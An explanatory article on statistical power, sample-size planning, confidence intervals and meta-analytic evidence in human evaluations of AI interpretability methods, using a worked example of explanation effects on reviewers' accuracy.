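# Statistical power and equivalence testing in human evaluations of interpretability

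## What do human evaluations of interpretability test, and what does a non-significant result mean?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why an AI system produces the outputs it does. Some methods highlight the words or pixels that most influenced a decision, some examine the internal activity of a language model (mechanistic interpretability), and some ask the model to write out its reasons. All of them are meant to inform people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". A user study tests whether an interpretability method helps the people it is meant for. Participants perform a task with or without the method, and researchers measure their performance or judgement. How much the result can establish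 depends heavily on the number of participants and the size of the method's true benefit.

An interpretability claim usually has two parts, one about the model and one about people, which need different evidence. A researcher can test whether a particular component drives a behaviour by altering the component and watching whether the behaviour changes, which requires no participants. The claim about people is that somebody who sees the explanation will predict the system better, or decide better, than somebody who does not. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible. They propose comparing methods that developers use to edit or steer a model with ordinary alternatives such as prompting. They conclude that testing methods meant to improve human decisions, speed or reliance typically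 requires human participants.

Analysis alone cannot settle whether an explanation helps people, and the reason is mathematical. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, imagine an ideal reasoner who has the features of a case and the model's prediction, and who knows how both relate to the truth. The explanation is a function of those features and that prediction, so the reasoner could work it out alone, and receiving it cannot raise expected performance. The argument does not apply when a person lacks some of the model's inputs, because the explanation can then carry new information. Otherwise, any benefit must come from the ways in which real people fall short of the ideal, such as overlooking a feature that matters. Whether a given explanation corrects these errors is an empirical question, so Guo and colleagues define its "behavioral value" as the causal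 effect of providing it to human decision-makers.

Human evaluations of interpretability matter for safety because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. Testing therefore stays incomplete, and a person who can inspect the system's reasoning has another way to notice trouble. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how closely they resemble actual use. Application-grounded evaluation has experts perform the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified version. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a proxy such as sparsity. They thought this last kind was most appropriate once human experiments had validated the type of model.

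Researchers often don't test explanation methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) did so. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study". An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers at leading conferences, put the share at one in five. By either estimate, most claims of explainability rest on algorithmic results and a few sample explanations.

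### What participants do

The task closest to "understanding the model" is predicting its output. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. In counterfactual simulation, the participant predicts how a change to the input would change the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) showed people a yes/no question and the answer of a "robot" (a language model), then asked them to predict the robot's answer to an altered question. The study used 50 questions with seven alterations each, and people predicted more accurately when they saw the model's own explanation than when they did not. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples during training and watch how the model responded, but they still predicted its output only slightly better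 than chance, with or without explanations. Some researchers now use AI agents as participants. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), agents predicted the behaviour of two open models no better with interpretability tools than from the transcript alone, though this result may not apply to people.

People can predict what a model will do without being able to use it well. A loan officer may foresee that the model will approve an application without knowing whether approval is wise. Studies of decision accuracy therefore leave the final decision to the participant and count how often it is correct. Studies of error detection count how many of the model's faults people find, which is the most direct measure available to an auditor of AI systems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that error detection was measured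 in several ways, including the number of bugs identified and the share of participants who noticed a bias.

Reliance is the degree to which people follow the AI. Agreeing with wrong outputs is overtrust, and rejecting correct ones is undertrust. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had AI support solved puzzles with six correct and four incorrect AI predictions, and the analysis separates agreement with the correct predictions from recovery from the incorrect ones. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 60% overall, with perfect agreement and no recovery. An explanation that merely sounds persuasive could push people toward that pattern, and total accuracy might hardly change.

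The easiest outcome to measure is self-report, through questionnaires about trust or ratings of how well participants think they understand the system. In their survey, Rong and colleagues found that explanations improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. One tool can even score higher than another on self-rated understanding and lower on tested understanding. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared *PatchLens*, their browser tool for inspecting a language model's internal states, with Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer knowledge questions correctly (57% against 67%). Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

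### Who is compared with whom

Each person works under one condition in a between-participant design and under all conditions in a within-participant design. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, slightly over 55% of studies were between-participant, about 30% were within-participant, and about 15% mixed the two. Within-participant designs need fewer people because comparing people with themselves removes differences in talent. This suits research with scarce experts; one study in the survey had fourteen medical professionals and another had five radiologists. The drawback is that practice can also change people's scores. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users predicted a model's outputs first without explanations and later with them, and the change in accuracy was used to estimate the explanation's effect. Practice could have raised the later score too, and a control group that repeats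 the task without explanations can show by how much.

The comparison group also affects what an evaluation measures. If the control participants see no AI output, the measured effect of the explanation includes any effect of the AI's answer. The cleaner comparison is the AI-only condition, in which people see the AI's output without an explanation.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, a team tests whether explanations help people judge if an AI system's outputs are correct. It randomly assigns 50 people to see outputs with explanations and 50 to see outputs without them (the AI-only group). Each person judges 20 outputs, so each output counts for five percentage points of that person's accuracy. The AI-only group averages 70% accuracy and the explanation group averages 72%.

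Individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so roughly two-thirds of people score within 12.5 points of their group's average. Much of that spread is luck. If everybody had the same 70% chance of being right on every output, scores over 20 outputs would still have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Two groups of 50 would therefore seldom have identical averages even if nobody saw an explanation. The standard error measures how much an average varies from sample to sample. For one group, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, or about 1.8 points. For the difference between the two groups, it is 2.5 points, which is larger than the observed gap of 2 points.

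The *null hypothesis* is that explanations make no difference to average accuracy. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. In the example, p is about 0.42. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With this cut-off, about five in a hundred such studies would give a significant result even if explanations made no difference. This proportion is the *false-positive rate*.

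The *standardised mean difference* (SMD, or d) is the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. In the example, it is 2 / 12.5 = 0.16. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. With 50 people per group, power is 51% for an SMD of 0.4, which is a five-point benefit here, and 17% for an SMD of 0.2, according to the power table in the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?*. The chapter also notes that most effective educational and therapeutic interventions seldom exceed an SMD of 0.3 or 0.4. The usual standard is 80% power, so the invented study was underpowered for any benefit of that size.

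### What the data leave open

A test of the null hypothesis checks one possible truth, that the effect is exactly zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recommend putting other possible effects to the same test and treating each p-value as a measure of how compatible that effect is with the data. For the example the calculation gives:

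| Assumed true effect of explanations on accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|
| −2 points (harm) | 0.11 |
| 0 (no effect) | 0.42 |
| +2 points (the observed gap) | 1.00 |
| +4 points | 0.42 |
| +5 points (one more output in 20 judged correctly) | 0.23 |
| +7 points | 0.05 |

The data fit a four-point benefit exactly as well as they fit no benefit. The *95% confidence interval* contains every effect whose p-value is above 0.05, and here it runs from about −3 to +7 points. Over many valid studies, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect, but that is not the probability that this one does. For reviewers who judge 1,000 outputs, a true effect of +7 points would mean about 70 more correct judgements, and an effect of −3 points would mean about 30 fewer. The results therefore don't show whether the true effect is a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm.

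A test can fail to find a significant difference even when a difference exists, but published research regularly reports such results as "no difference". Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles present it as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. Nobody has made the same count for interpretability, but its user studies borrow psychology's methods and probably repeat some of its mistakes. Training only partly prevents such mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found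 widespread misreadings among researchers and statistics teachers as well as students. Showing confidence intervals instead of p-values reduced some of the errors, but many remained.

The results section of *Explain, Edit, and Understand* begins by reporting no evidence that explanations improve prediction, but ends by asserting that even for simple linear models "explanations do not improve simulation accuracy". The paper calls this a "stronger negative result" than earlier ones, partly because participants had more opportunity to explore the model. That opportunity addresses the objection that participants explored the model too little for the explanations to help, but it does not narrow the range of effects compatible with the data, which depends on the number of participants and test items and on how much scores vary.

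Lincroft and colleagues handled the same situation better. In their study of 61 participants, PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer of 13 questions correctly than Transformer Explainer users, with an interval from −2.78 to +0.34 for the difference. They reported that their design could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more, and they did not claim that either tool was better or that the two were equivalent. The interval excludes a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question, but it includes a Transformer Explainer advantage of nearly three questions. To conclude that two conditions are practically the same, a researcher needs to run an equivalence test instead.

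Several non-significant studies together also don't prove that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues describe five studies, each with p = 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard method of combining them yields p = 0.01.

With a safety-relevant method, these misreadings can lead to two opposite mistakes. A team may trust a useless tool because its test was one of the 5% that give a false positive when there is no effect, or because the team mistook high user ratings for better performance. It may also keep the tool because it did "no significant harm", although reviewers in the worked example could do three points worse with it. Auditors then approve systems with more confidence than their ability to find faults justifies. The opposite mistake is to discard a useful tool because its benefit was not significant, and so keep missing errors that it would have helped people catch.

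The 0.05 cut-off limits the false positive rate to 5% whatever the sample size, but it does not limit how often a study misses a real benefit. If explanations had a true benefit of five points, a study with 50 people per group would miss it about half the time, and one with 20 per group would miss it about three-quarters of the time.

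## How many participants does a study need?

A study needs enough participants to make the chance of missing a real benefit acceptably low. That number depends on the standard error of the difference between the groups, which shrinks as the groups grow.

### The two-group formula

Let n be the number of people in each group and σ the standard deviation of individual scores. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). Dividing by σ converts it to the scale of the SMD (d), where it is √(2/n).

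A two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall short in half of all studies, and power would be 50%. For 80% power the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true effect must therefore be 2.8 standard errors from zero, the figure that Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, also give. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula:

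**n per group = 2 × (z for significance + z for power)² / d²**

For 80% power, the numerator is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which raises the numerator to about 21.

| True SMD | Benefit in the worked example | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 points | 25 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 points | 63 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 5 points | 99 | 132 |
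| 0.3 | 3.75 points | 175 | 234 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 393 | 526 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 points | 1,570 | 2,102 |

The t-test that researchers usually run needs about one more person per group than the formula gives, so many textbooks list 64 per group for an SMD of 0.5. The formula divides by the square of the effect size, so halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

With 50 people per group, the standard error is 0.2. A five-point benefit (an SMD of 0.4) is then only two standard errors from zero, so power is about 51%. To reach 80% power, the team needs about 100 people per group. Solving the formula for the effect size instead gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a design can detect with a chosen power. At 80% power, it is 7 points with 50 people per group and 11 points with 20.

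Choosing d is the hard part. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) planned for samples of 187 to 286 people by assuming a "medium" effect, but used that label for both a Cohen's d of 0.25 and a Cohen's f of 0.25. Cohen's f, another standardised measure, is half of d when there are two equal groups. In a plain two-group comparison, detecting an f of 0.25 would take 63 people per group, while detecting a d of 0.25 would take 252. It is safer to specify a benefit in the units of the task, such as five points of accuracy, and convert it to d. Even then, having 80% power to detect a five-point benefit doesn't imply that explanations deliver one. Gelman and Carlin warn that the smallest effect researchers consider important may still be larger than the true effect.

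### Many judgements from few people

Each person in the worked example judges 20 outputs. The variance of their scores has two parts:

**variance of scores = variance between people + noise variance of one judgement / number of judgements**

More judgements shrink only the second part. In the example, people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and luck over 20 judgements adds about 10. (Variances add, not standard deviations, so the total is 12.5.) If all outputs are equally hard and explanations help everyone by five points, the required sample changes as follows:

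| Judgements per person | Standard deviation of scores | SMD of a five-point benefit | People per group, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.1 points | 0.31 | 163 |
| 20 | 12.5 points | 0.40 | 99 |
| 40 | 10.3 points | 0.49 | 66 |
| 80 | 8.9 points | 0.56 | 50 |
| No limit | 7.3 points | 0.68 | 34 |

Doubling the task from 20 to 40 judgements cuts the required sample by 33 people per group, and doubling it again cuts only 16 more. Longer sessions make sense when participants are experts who are hard to recruit, but the study needs at least 34 people per group however long the sessions are.

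The table also shows that the same five-point benefit can have an SMD of 0.31 or 0.56, depending on the length of the task. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) demonstrated this with data from 1,020 people who each responded to 420 words. A difference of about 16 milliseconds in reaction time had an SMD of 0.19 when averaged over 20 words per person, 0.39 with 80 words and 0.87 with all 420. SMDs from two user studies are therefore hard to compare unless both report how many items each person saw.

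The 100 people in the example make 2,000 judgements, but judgements by the same person aren't independent, because more careful people tend to be right more often. An analyst who treats all 2,000 as independent gets a standard error of about 2.05 points instead of 2.5, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 11%. If ten people per group judged 100 outputs each, the number of judgements would be the same but the false-positive rate would be about 30%. The analyst can avoid this error by calculating one score per person and comparing those scores.

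Ratings of AI outputs have the same structure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how individual raters behave across items raised the number of raters needed from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

### When everyone sees the same items

Researchers sample outputs as well as people, and they usually want their conclusion to hold for outputs that nobody in the study saw. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show how to include both kinds of sampling in a power calculation. If both groups judge the same outputs, differences in difficulty mostly cancel. The explanations may still help a lot on some outputs and mislead people on others, and that variation does not cancel. With q outputs, and with τ for the standard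 deviation of the benefit from one output to another, the standard error of the average benefit is approximately:

**standard error = √(2σ²/n + τ²/q)**

Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term. Suppose the benefit in the worked example averages 5 points but varies across outputs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 people per group and 20 outputs, the standard error rises from 2.5 to about 3.4 points, and power falls from 51% to about 32%. Even with unlimited participants, the standard error would stay above 2.2 points and power could not exceed about 60%. With 80 outputs, the maximum power would be above 99%.

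Judd and colleagues think many researchers assume that a study with enough participants will always have adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets (the people, words or other stimuli that participants respond to).

A study can use more targets without lengthening anyone's session. If 30 people give 15 responses each, the study uses 15 targets when everyone sees the same ones and 450 when everyone sees different ones. A compromise is to form three groups of ten people, each with its own 15 targets, for 45 in total. Adding targets is often easy in interpretability research because a model can generate as many outputs as the researchers want. Most of the work is in establishing which of those outputs are correct.

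### Estimating power by simulation

Simple formulas do not cover every design, and few fit a study with right-or-wrong answers, several conditions and people who drop out. Researchers can instead simulate the planned study many times and count how often it succeeds. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, set out a general procedure for research on language technology:

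1. Choose the statistical test and the significance threshold that the real study will use.
2. Write a process that generates artificial data from a sample size, an assumed true effect and other quantities such as variances.
3. Generate one artificial study, then calculate its observed effect and p-value.
4. Repeat the third step many times, often thousands.
5. Count the artificial studies in which the p-value is at or below the threshold and the effect has the correct sign. Their share of the total is the estimated power.

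In the simplest example, a study asks which of two dialogue systems people prefer, and the researchers assume that 65% of the population prefers system B. They simulate each participant's choice as a coin toss weighted 65% toward B, then test whether the share preferring B differs from 50%. The result is significant in more than 80% of simulated studies with 100 participants, but in about 30% of those with 25. Since nobody knows the true preference in advance, Card and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of assumed values.

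When several people judge several items, the process in the second step has to include both sources of variation. Card and colleagues use a mixed-effects model, which has this form:

**score = baseline + person + item + (average effect + person's deviation + item's deviation) × condition + noise**

"Person" and "item" stand for general tendencies, such as a lenient rater or an easy question. The two deviations let the effect differ between people and between items. A simulation therefore needs seven numbers: the baseline, the average effect and five standard deviations. Card and colleagues estimated them from large rating datasets and built a low-variance and a high-variance scenario. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the effect was 0.04 across raters and 0.13 across items in one scenario, and 0.11 across raters and 0.14 across items in the other.

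In the worked example, the team would draw an ability for each of the 100 people, and a difficulty and a benefit from explanation for each output. These values give the probability that a given person judges a given output correctly. The team would use these probabilities to simulate each of the 2,000 judgements at random, then run its planned analysis on the simulated data. Each person works under only one condition, so the real data could not separate a person's ability from their response to explanations, but the simulation can include both.

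Simulating more studies gives a more precise estimate of power. Card and colleagues simulated 200 studies for each setting, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points when power is 80%. With 2,000 simulated studies, the margin is below two points.

A small pilot study can provide estimates of the variances, but its estimate of the effect is too imprecise to plan around. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) is a good example of how to handle this. The researchers fitted a model to data from 57 pilot participants, kept its estimates of variation, and replaced its main effects and interaction with values they chose themselves. A simulation with these values showed more than 80% power with 300 participants, and the final sample had 304.

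For an ordinary two-group comparison, simulation offers little advantage over direct calculation. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, in *I have the (Developer) Power!*, compared the two approaches for studies of usable security. For a simple comparison, simulation gave 14 people per group and direct calculation gave 15, but for the most demanding follow-up comparison the figures were 130 and 159. Only 8 of 74 quantitative papers in that field from 2020 and 2021 used a power analysis to plan the sample.

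### Testing whether some people benefit more

Researchers often want to know whether explanations help novices more than experts. Suppose half of each group in the worked example are novices. The benefit among novices is then estimated from half the data, so its standard error is √2 times as large as the overall one, and the same is true for experts. The standard error of the difference between the two benefits is √2 times as large as that of either benefit, which makes it twice the overall standard error.

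Detecting a five-point difference between the novices' benefit and the experts' benefit therefore takes about 800 people in total, four times the 200 needed to detect a five-point overall benefit. Detecting a 2.5-point difference takes about 3,200. The original study of 100 people would have 17% power to detect the five-point difference.

In pretest data from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people rated outreach by an AI 0.35 points higher than outreach by a human when the purpose was to inform, and 0.75 points higher when it was to persuade. A simulation with 1,800 people gave 100% power to detect both main effects, but 90% power to detect the difference between the 0.35-point and 0.75-point gaps.

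Some researchers test each subgroup separately and report that explanations "helped novices but not experts" because only one result was significant. If explanations help both subgroups equally and each test has 50% power, half of such studies will find a significant benefit in exactly one subgroup.

### Why significant results from small studies mislead

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the worked example the standard error is 2.5 points, so a gap must be at least 4.9 points to be significant. If the true benefit is 2.5 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least double the truth. Gelman and Carlin call the average size of significant estimates, divided by the true effect, the *exaggeration ratio*. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, so that a helpful method appears harmful or a harmful one helpful.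 Their method gives these values for 50 people per group:

| True benefit | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | 8% | 6.0 points | 4.8 | 9% |
| 2.5 points | 17% | 6.2 points | 2.5 | 1% |
| 5 points | 51% | 6.9 points | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 7 points | 80% | 7.8 points | 1.1 | practically none |

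The third column hardly changes. A study of this size that finds a significant difference will typically report a gap of six to eight points, whether explanations truly improve accuracy by one point or by seven, so the reported gap depends more on the sample size than on the method.

A large sample can have the same problem if the plausible effects are tiny. Gelman and Carlin reexamined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios led them to expect a true difference well under one point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

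Exaggerated results also lead later studies to recruit too few people. Suppose the true benefit is 2.5 points, but the published estimate is 6.2 points because only the significant study was published. A second team that puts 6.2 points into the formula will recruit 64 people per group, when 80% power for the true benefit requires 393. Its study will have about 20% power. If it finds no significant benefit, readers may conclude that the first result was false, though the benefit is real.

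### Gaining power without recruiting more people

The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* points out that reducing noise in the outcome measure raises power by increasing the standardized mean difference (SMD). Longer tasks and clearer questions both reduce this noise. Changing the study design can lower the number of participants needed by more.

**Within-participant designs** reduce the number of participants needed the most in the worked example. If everyone judged 20 outputs with explanations and 20 without, the study would need about 65 people in total, instead of 200, for 80% power to detect a five-point benefit. If each person still made only 20 judgements, ten per condition, it would need about 130. Both figures are too low if the benefit varies from person to person.

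A sample can be large enough for one comparison but too small for another. *Bloom* (2025) used 54 participants to test an app that supports behaviour change with a language model. It concluded that the study could detect moderate changes within people but not small or moderate differences between two versions of the app. For this sample, the formulas above give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.4 standard deviations of the change scores for the first comparison and nearly 0.8 standard deviations of individual scores for the second.

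Besides practice effects, Judd and colleagues mention two other problems with testing the same participants in every condition: carry-over from one condition to the next, and participants who guess the purpose of the study. Carry-over is a particular risk with explanations because they may teach people how the model behaves. Somebody who has learned from 20 explanations that the model ignores negation will still know it when the explanations are removed, which shrinks the measured benefit. Varying the order of conditions balances simple practice effects but does not remove this kind of learning.

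Within-participant designs also have their own sample-size formula, and it is easy to make mistakes. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) states that 16 people are enough for a repeated-measures t-test to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations of the difference scores with 80% power. The standard calculation gives about 90 people, and a study with 16 would have about 20% power.

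**Covariates** are measurements taken before the experiment, such as expertise or pretest accuracy, that help to predict the final score. Adjusting for a covariate that correlates with the score at r multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. In the worked example, a pretest of 20 judgements would correlate with the main task at only about 0.35, because chance strongly affects both scores, and would reduce the required sample by about 12%. Adding those 20 judgements to the main task would reduce it by a third. Covariates are most attractive when collecting them takes no extra effort. Researchers must choose them before seeing the results, since trying several and keeping the one that gives the most favourable result raises the false-positive rate.

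**Planned interim looks** let a study stop early. Without a correction, testing at the 0.05 level raises the false-positive rate to about 8% with two looks and about 14% with five. Card and colleagues note that someone who keeps adding participants until the result is significant will always reach significance eventually. Sequential designs control the false-positive rate by using a stricter threshold at each look. A guide from the University of Guelph advises researchers to fix the number of looks before collecting data and to consider preregistering it.

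One common correction for testing twice uses a significance threshold of 0.029 both times. In the worked example, the team would test after 55 people per group and, if necessary, again after 110. If the true benefit is five points, the team has a 46% chance of stopping at the first test, and the average sample is about 85 per group instead of 99. If explanations have no effect, the team will nearly always need all 110. Stopping early also worsens exaggeration. A positive result at the first test requires a gap of at least 5.2 points, so every team that stopped there would overestimate a true benefit of five.

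### The dispute over power calculated after the results

When a result is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the study's *observed power*, which is the power it would have if the true effect equaled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that this adds nothing to the p-value, because for any given test each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%. In the worked example, the observed gap of 2 points has a p-value of 0.42, which corresponds to an observed power of about 13%.

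Of two non-significant studies, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, so it provides more evidence against "no effect". Advocates of observed power get this backwards when they treat a non-significant result with high observed power as good support for "no effect".

Hoenig and Heisey extend this criticism to the use of minimum detectable effects as upper limits on the true effect. In their example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.03 is just short of significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 4. The study had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, but its data do not exclude an effect of that size. Similarly, in Lincroft and colleagues' comparison of PatchLens and Transformer Explainer, the confidence interval included a difference larger than the smallest one the design could reliably detect.

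Recent AI papers report statistical power both well and badly. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, reports minimum detectable effects of 11.7 percentage points for its main study and 17.2 for a smaller one, which show how sensitive each design was. It also reports "retrospective power" above 0.997 for its four main results, which only restates that their p-values were very small. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) calculated after the fact that its design could reliably detect a gap of 0.10 between two scoring methods. The observed gap was 0.07, and the paper concludes only that the method did not meet its criterion, without claiming that the two methods are equivalent.

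Calculating power from an effect size chosen in advance avoids the circularity of using the observed estimate. The preregistration for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) put power at 97.5% for a planned set of 23 model checkpoints, but the completed experiment had less than the required 80%. The paper therefore concludes that the experiment could not settle the question at the registered effect size. It rejects calculating power from the observed estimate as "a circular restatement of the same p-value".

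Some statisticians reject post-hoc power calculations entirely. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference of observational studies* (2025) calls power analysis on fixed, already analysed data misleading. A 2026 defence, Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations*, replies that the timing of a calculation cannot make it invalid. In one study it discusses, the SMD is 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.80. Observed power is 65%, but the interval is compatible with true power anywhere from 6% to 99%. Critics consider such a range useless, yet some recommend planning the next study from the same uncertain estimate. The defence also argues that very strong results are informative, because if an estimate is six standard errors from zero, even the lower end of its interval implies about 98% power.

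Its best argument is that a set of studies can reveal selective reporting that no single p-value can. If five studies each had a 30% chance of a significant result, the chance that all five would be significant is 0.24%. When a literature reports such a run, researchers have probably left out nonsignificant results or chosen the analyses that gave significant ones.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Replication Index accepts that observed power cannot help to interpret a single non-significant result, which is what most user studies that find no benefit have. Its objection to planning from noisy estimates is correct but does not apply to a team that picks its effect size because a benefit of that size would matter. Gelman and Carlin offer a workable rule that researchers can calculate power, exaggeration and sign errors after a study if they take the assumed effect from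 outside the study's own data. The calculation that 50 people per group give 51% power to detect a five-point benefit follows this rule and is equally valid before and after the experiment. The confidence interval is still better for judging which effects the data exclude.

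## How large are the measured benefits of explanations, and how many studies could detect them?

The effect size in a power calculation can come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of how accurately people make decisions with and without explanations.

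### What the pooled studies found

Haag searched three databases, followed citations in both directions, and found 27 reports containing the 33 studies. In each study, separate groups of people classified cases, deciding, for example, whether a mushroom was edible or a borrower would repay a loan. Performance was the share of a person's decisions that were correct. The explanations highlighted influential features, showed similar cases, or described a change that would have reversed the AI's prediction.

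Haag excluded within-participant designs because people may carry what they learn from one condition into the next. He also excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output and studies that showed explanations only after the task. He dropped another 82 reports because they had no suitable control group, and eight more because they gave no usable standard deviation and their authors did not reply to his emails. The pooled estimates therefore apply to people who classify cases while they can see an explanation. They do not cover forward simulation or open-ended searches for faults in a language model.

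People who saw the AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who had no support, with a pooled SMD of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). But this difference includes any benefit from the predictions themselves. When the comparison group saw the predictions without explanations, the SMD was 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). In the worked example, where individual scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about 1.1 percentage points in accuracy.

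The two estimates come from different sets of comparisons, so their difference is only a rough estimate of what the AI's prediction contributes. They still suggest that most of the improvement comes from the prediction and little from the explanation. However, some AI-only groups also saw the model's confidence score. If the score helped them, the measured benefit of explanations would be smaller than in a comparison with predictions alone.

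Earlier meta-analyses found similar estimates but drew a different conclusion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine papers and found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. Haag describes its estimate as a small advantage that was not significant. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 16 studies and also reported no detectable effect, with an estimate of 0.09 and an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. By 2026 the estimate was still 0.09, but additional studies had narrowed the interval enough to exclude zero. The change from "no detectable effect" to "significant improvement" therefore reflects more data, not a larger benefit. The three analyses share some of their studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

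### Weak studies report larger benefits

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns, and four had a high risk. The most common problem was missing information about how researchers assigned people to groups. Other problems included excluding eligible participants after assignment and reporting results selectively. The last column below applies the two-group formula from the previous section to each estimate.

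| Comparison | Pooled SMD | 95% confidence interval | People per group for 80% power (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and AI against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 60 |
| Explanations against AI-only, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1,940 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 6,280 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 1,300 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 200 |
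| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 3,200 |

The differences between the three risk groups are significant (p = 0.02), and Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.09. The middle group is hard to interpret because Haag's p-value of 0.02 for it is inconsistent with the interval in the table, which includes zero. Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled benefit is no longer significant, although the estimate falls only from 0.09 to 0.07.

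Haag rated a study as low-risk when a missing study protocol was the only concern, because preregistration is uncommon in many of these research areas. Some selective reporting could therefore remain among the low-risk studies.

Selective publication could also inflate the average. If small studies are published mainly when their results are significant, they will show larger effects than large studies do. A funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its standard error, would then be asymmetric. Haag tested for this with Egger's regression, found no significant asymmetry (p = 0.52), and concluded that selective publication is unlikely to have biased the results.

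That conclusion is too strong, because the test was imprecise. Egger's model shifts each study's result by an intercept multiplied by the study's standard error. Haag estimated the intercept at 0.27, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.07. A study with 50 people per group has a standard error of 0.2, so the upper limit would shift its result upward by about 0.21, more than twice the pooled benefit. The data are compatible both with no publication bias and with enough bias to account for the whole pooled benefit.

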